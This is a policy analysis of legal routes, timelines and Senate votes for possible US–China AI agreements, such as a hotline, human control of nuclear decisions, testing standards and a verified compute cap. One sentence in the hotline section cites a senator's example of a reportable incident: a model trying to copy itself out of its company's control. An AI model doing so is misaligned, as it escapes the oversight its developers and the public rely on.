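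The Standing Committee needs a simple majority of its members and normally meets every two months, so it can ratify an agreement quickly when China's leaders want it to. It ratified the Paris Agreement on climate change on 3 September 2016, 134 days after China signed. President Obama joined for the United States the same day by executive agreement, without seeking the Senate's consent. So the two countries can use different domestic procedures for the same text. Trump has since taken the United States out of the Paris Agreement twice.

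Ratification can also stall in China. It signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, and its government later sent the treaty to the legislature, but the country has still not ratified it.

Beijing has not said what form it wants an AI agreement to take. Judging by its record, it would probably prefer a general political statement that each government can publish in its own words. Xi also called for shared international rules and technical standards in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump opposes global rules, so both are most likely to accept a short bilateral statement.

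### An incident hotline

A hotline does not limit weapons, so the President alone could agree to one, in binding or non-binding form. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their hotline agreement on 20 June 1963, and the line was working 71 days later. Their 1987 agreement on centres for exchanging nuclear notifications took six and a half months to put into practice. The AI channel announced in September 2026 had shown no public sign of operating after ten weeks, which is still within the range of two to seven months given by these two cases.

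A binding hotline agreement probably wouldn't need a vote in China either. The State Council could approve it, or the responsible ministry could file it.

The line would be of little use if the American government did not know about incidents inside private laboratories. The government can ask companies to report them, but a general reporting requirement would need a statute. In May 2026, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to officials to ask which incidents companies should have to report, such as Chinese theft of a model or a model's attempt to copy itself out of the company's control. His office published the letter in *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026).

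### Human control of military decisions

The United States could promise to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions without changing its policy. In the annual defence law passed in December 2024, Congress declared that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a President's decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise would also not require a new law to bind laboratories, because the armed forces control their own systems and can set terms in their contracts.

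A binding version would probably avoid the 1961 statute too, because it would restrict how the United States uses its weapons without limiting the number or kinds it has. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea similarly restricted what naval crews could do, and Nixon made it on his own authority. This is an inference from the statute's wording and past practice, and senators could dispute it.

A ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human approval would probably count as a militarily significant limit, because it would prevent the United States from fielding a whole class of weapon. If the ban were binding, the President would need a treaty or legislation.

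The understanding that Bessent reported from Shenzhen is too vague to classify with confidence. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes in its headline that neither side has explained how the rule will work. As a political commitment, the understanding needs no vote in either country and could take effect as soon as the leaders agree, although new orders and training might take several months. If the two governments made it binding, China might treat it as a political treaty and send it to the Standing Committee.

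### Shared testing standards

Government experts could compare testing methods under existing law, within the limits of secrecy rules and export controls. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings, recommends this approach. Each side would explain how it identifies and reduces a specific risk that both recognise, without negotiating formal commitments.

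The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has more experience testing advanced models than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI let it examine theirs. But CAISI cannot block a release, and all its agreements with companies are voluntary, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. An executive order of June 2026 encourages companies to give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing certain models, a review that the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) also describes as voluntary.

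The United States could therefore promise to share its methods, but it could not promise that every American laboratory would follow them, because compulsory testing would need a new statute. The order also classifies its benchmark for dangerous cyber capabilities, so officials could not easily share it with China.

The Asia Society suggests that it may be easier to start with nuclear, biological and chemical misuse, because neither government wants other countries or groups to gain those capabilities. The US agency responsible for nuclear weapons has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024. Several Chinese agencies have a role in AI safety, but none has clear authority to evaluate advanced models, so American testers may have no obvious counterpart.

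The Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years and to produce several layers of cooperation instead of a single treaty. Negotiation would take up much of that time. Once the governments had agreed on standards, their agencies might need 3 to 12 months to adopt them. Passing a US law on compulsory testing and writing the rules for it would probably take one to three years.

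### A verified cap or pause

A cap might ban training any model with more than a set amount of computing power, and a pause would stop such training for a fixed time. Laboratories could agree to either voluntarily, but a company could then resume such training whenever it chose. China would therefore have little reason to accept inspections at home in return.

The US government already has some power over AI companies. In 2026 it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, wrote in Persuasion that this forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and a more powerful model, Mythos. But export controls govern foreign access to a technology, and a company training a model in the United States with American staff may not be exporting anything.

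The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, is also a weak basis for a cap. President Biden used it in 2023 to make companies report their largest training runs, a requirement that Trump later revoked. A cap would be much more onerous than that requirement because it would stop some runs. The Supreme Court expects clear authority from Congress for rules of great economic importance, so a cap based on an old statute would be vulnerable in court. Congress could almost certainly pass a new law imposing a cap under its power to regulate commerce.

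Foreign inspectors would raise a separate legal problem, because the Constitution generally requires a warrant or the owner's consent to search private premises. Resolving this problem took years for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Congress passed the law governing inspections of American companies in October 1998, 18 months after the Senate approved the convention, and inspections of chemical plants began in 2000.

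The House would therefore have to vote on a verified cap whichever route the President chose. If he submitted it as a treaty, he would need the votes of 67 senators and then a statute to bind the laboratories. A joint resolution could both approve the agreement and bind the laboratories. It would need 60 votes in the Senate if opponents filibustered. The resolution would also satisfy the 1961 statute, so it would not matter whether advanced models count as armaments. Senators could still insist that the President submit the agreement as a treaty.

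Supporters and opponents of a cap disagree about whether anyone could verify it. Miotti argues in *Persuasion* that advanced AI depends on a few suppliers of chips and chip-making machines, and on data centres large enough to see from space. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, replies in *AI Dialogue with China* that AI has no equivalent of a warship's tonnage, and that a lawful research programme looks the same as an unlawful one.

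Both arguments have some merit. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show whether it is training a new model or running an old one. A limit on the number of advanced chips would be easier to check from outside than a limit on how companies use them. Checking use would require inspectors or reliable records from the machines. Miotti also accepts that monitoring may become impossible within a few years if developers learn to build powerful models with fewer resources.

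The INF Treaty entered into force less than six months after signature, but it did not regulate hundreds of private facilities. The median for major US arms treaties was 32 months, and a law on inspections could add more than a year. For a US–China AI agreement, 12 to 48 months is a reasonable range if it succeeds, but it could easily fail. In China, foreign access to data centres would probably conflict with secrecy laws, and that conflict would require the Standing Committee to ratify the agreement.

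### What members of Congress want

Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, made the most ambitious proposal. On 13 September 2026 he said Trump must negotiate "a comprehensive treaty" with Xi to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, Common Dreams reported. He compared the proposed treaty to the INF Treaty. The same day, Trump said the United States was ahead of China in AI and he wanted to keep it that way.

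Ten days later, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wrote to Trump before his Washington summit with Xi. They asked for common rules on testing advanced systems and urged him to consider a mutual pause, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). The letter also sought human control of autonomous systems and "technological verification of any agreed upon terms", as quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. The committee's Democrats described the goal as "a formal agreement", which could mean a treaty or an executive agreement.

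The Greek news site Enikos (2026), citing Politico, reported that the letter contradicted a speech Trump had just made to the United Nations, in which he rejected limits on AI development. His administration has accepted talks with China but has shown no interest in a cap.

In his May letter, Banks wrote that the United States should discuss an AI policy with China only if it would be worth adopting alone, even if China cheated. Many Republicans might accept this test. A hotline, human control of nuclear weapons and some testing standards would probably pass it. A pause would fail it for anyone who thinks the United States must stay ahead, because the value of a pause depends on China stopping too.

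Neither party is united on the issue. When the administration announced plans for talks in May, the Republican James Lankford told Semafor that he wanted "some kind of international agreement". Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, doubted that China was trustworthy and feared it would steal American technology. Another Democrat, Andy Kim, was open to talks but wanted to see the details.

In September the Republican Steve Daines praised Trump's engagement with Xi, while the Democrat Ron Wyden accused the President of "giving away the store", according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash*. Some senators favour both competition and talks. Chris Coons, a Democrat, joined the Republican Tom Cotton in November 2025 to propose a resolution on preserving American dominance in AI (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America's artificial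 intelligence dominance*, 2025). Six months later Coons signed a statement in which the Senate Foreign Relations Democrats called dialogue with China important but said Trump's Beijing summit had achieved nothing for Americans.

### The votes after the 2026 election

Democrats won control of the Senate in November 2026 and will hold 56 seats to the Republicans' 44 (CBS News, 2026). The Democratic total includes two senators who caucus with the party (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). The outgoing Senate sits until early January 2027. Republicans had a 53–47 majority in it (Scripps News, 2026, *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans*).

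| Votes needed from the other party to reach 67 | Outgoing Senate | New Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans needed, if every Democrat votes yes | 20 | 11 |
| Democrats needed, if every Republican votes yes | 14 | 23 |

These figures assume that all 100 senators vote. Either party could defeat a treaty by itself in the new Senate. If every Democrat supported it, a joint resolution would need only four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, but it would also have to pass the House.

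Winning eleven Republican votes is plausible, since 13 Republicans voted for New START in 2010. But Trump is due to remain President until January 2029, and senators cannot vote on a treaty that he does not submit. If he did sign an AI treaty, many Republicans would probably support him, as most Republican senators supported Reagan in 1988. He would then need 23 Democrats if his party were united, or more if Republicans such as Banks opposed him. He could start with the 17 who signed the September letter, although they might reject a weaker deal than the one they requested.

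A Democrat will also chair the Foreign Relations Committee from January, and the Democratic leader will control the floor schedule. Neither can force Trump to negotiate, but they can hold hearings on an informal deal and delay a treaty they dislike.

### A treaty, an informal deal or nothing

The usual argument for a ratified treaty is that it is more likely to last, although Presidents have also left treaties without asking Congress. A vote of 67 senators would show China that the agreement had support in both parties and might survive the next election.

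Funding is a weaker argument for a treaty. A treaty cannot appropriate money, but bargaining over one can lead the government to promise more funding, as it did for the nuclear weapons complex during the New START debate. An AI treaty might lead to similar promises for CAISI's testers, though Congress could fund them without one.

The argument for informal steps is that they are fast and AI is changing quickly. A treaty that set a limit in units of computing power could become outdated before it entered into force, because better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computing power. Two governments can revise a political commitment as soon as they agree, whereas START II needed a new Senate vote just to change its deadline. Negotiators could reduce this problem by letting a joint commission update technical details, but senators would probably insist on approving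 any important change.

The R Street Institute favours talks, voluntary norms and crisis channels, but not signed limits. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the major powers' battleships. By the time Japan withdrew in the 1930s, the other navies had spent years planning around those limits. The institute also cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed while secretly building a huge weapons programme.

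The two examples differ in how strongly they count against a verified agreement. Japan gave two years' notice before its obligations ended, so the other powers at least had a warning. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, so the Soviet deception is evidence against promises nobody can check, including the informal US–China understandings on AI. The institute's objection is much stronger against an unverified pause than against a hotline, because a government would gain little by cheating on a hotline.

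The best form therefore depends on what each country would lose if the other broke the agreement. For a hotline or an exchange of testing methods, the loss is small, and speed matters more than permanence. But a country that paused training while its rival secretly continued could lose its lead in a technology that both consider vital. An agreement to pause training therefore needs reliable verification and a law that binds the laboratories. Without both, it would be safer not to sign.

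### How to word a forecast

Forecasters often ask whether two countries will "reach an agreement", but that phrase does not specify what has to happen. The existing understandings show how much the answer depends on how the question is worded.

| Event required for a "yes" | Lima, November 2024 | Incident channel, September 2026 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government announces it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
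| Both governments publish the commitment | Yes | Yes, with different details | No |
| Both governments sign one text | No | No | No |
| A binding agreement enters into force | No | No | No |

News headlines are an unreliable way to decide the Shenzhen case. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) attributes the promise to both leaders in its headline, although China has not publicly confirmed it.

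A clearer question would be "Will the United States and China sign a single written text between 1 January and 31 December 2027 that commits both to notify each other of AI incidents?" It should state that interviews, fact sheets and separate summaries do not count. It should also say whether a non-binding text counts and which official publication will be used to determine the answer. The State Department classifies agreements as binding or non-binding in its reports to Congress, but these often arrive late, so the question should allow extra time for checking.

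The President ratifies treaties, so forecasters should ask whether the Senate will agree to a resolution of ratification, not whether it will ratify a treaty. The Senate's records can confirm the answer. Forecasters should ask separately about entry into force.

As an example, suppose the question is whether the two countries will sign a binding cap on frontier training by 30 June 2027 and bring it into force by 31 December 2028. The calculation needs four assumptions:

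1. There is a 5 per cent chance that both governments announce a cap by June 2027. This is a judgement based on Trump's opposition.
2. If they announce one, there is a 40 per cent chance that they also sign a binding text by then. This is a judgement too, since none of their AI understandings has led to a signed text.
3. If they sign, there is a 40 per cent chance that an ordinary arms agreement would enter into force within 18 months. Of the 14 major arms treaties and the SALT I Interim Agreement, six out of 15 did so.
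4. There is a 50 per cent chance that the law on laboratories and inspections does not cause the agreement to miss the deadline. No close precedent exists, so this is the least certain figure.

Multiplying these gives a 0.4 per cent chance that a cap is in force by the deadline (0.05 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.004). That is less than a tenth of the 5 per cent chance of an announcement, and a fifth of the 2 per cent chance of a signature. If a serious AI accident raised the chance of an announcement to 20 per cent and nothing else changed, the chance of a cap in force by the deadline would still be 1.6 per cent. An accident might also make Congress act faster, in which case the forecaster should raise the last two figures as well.
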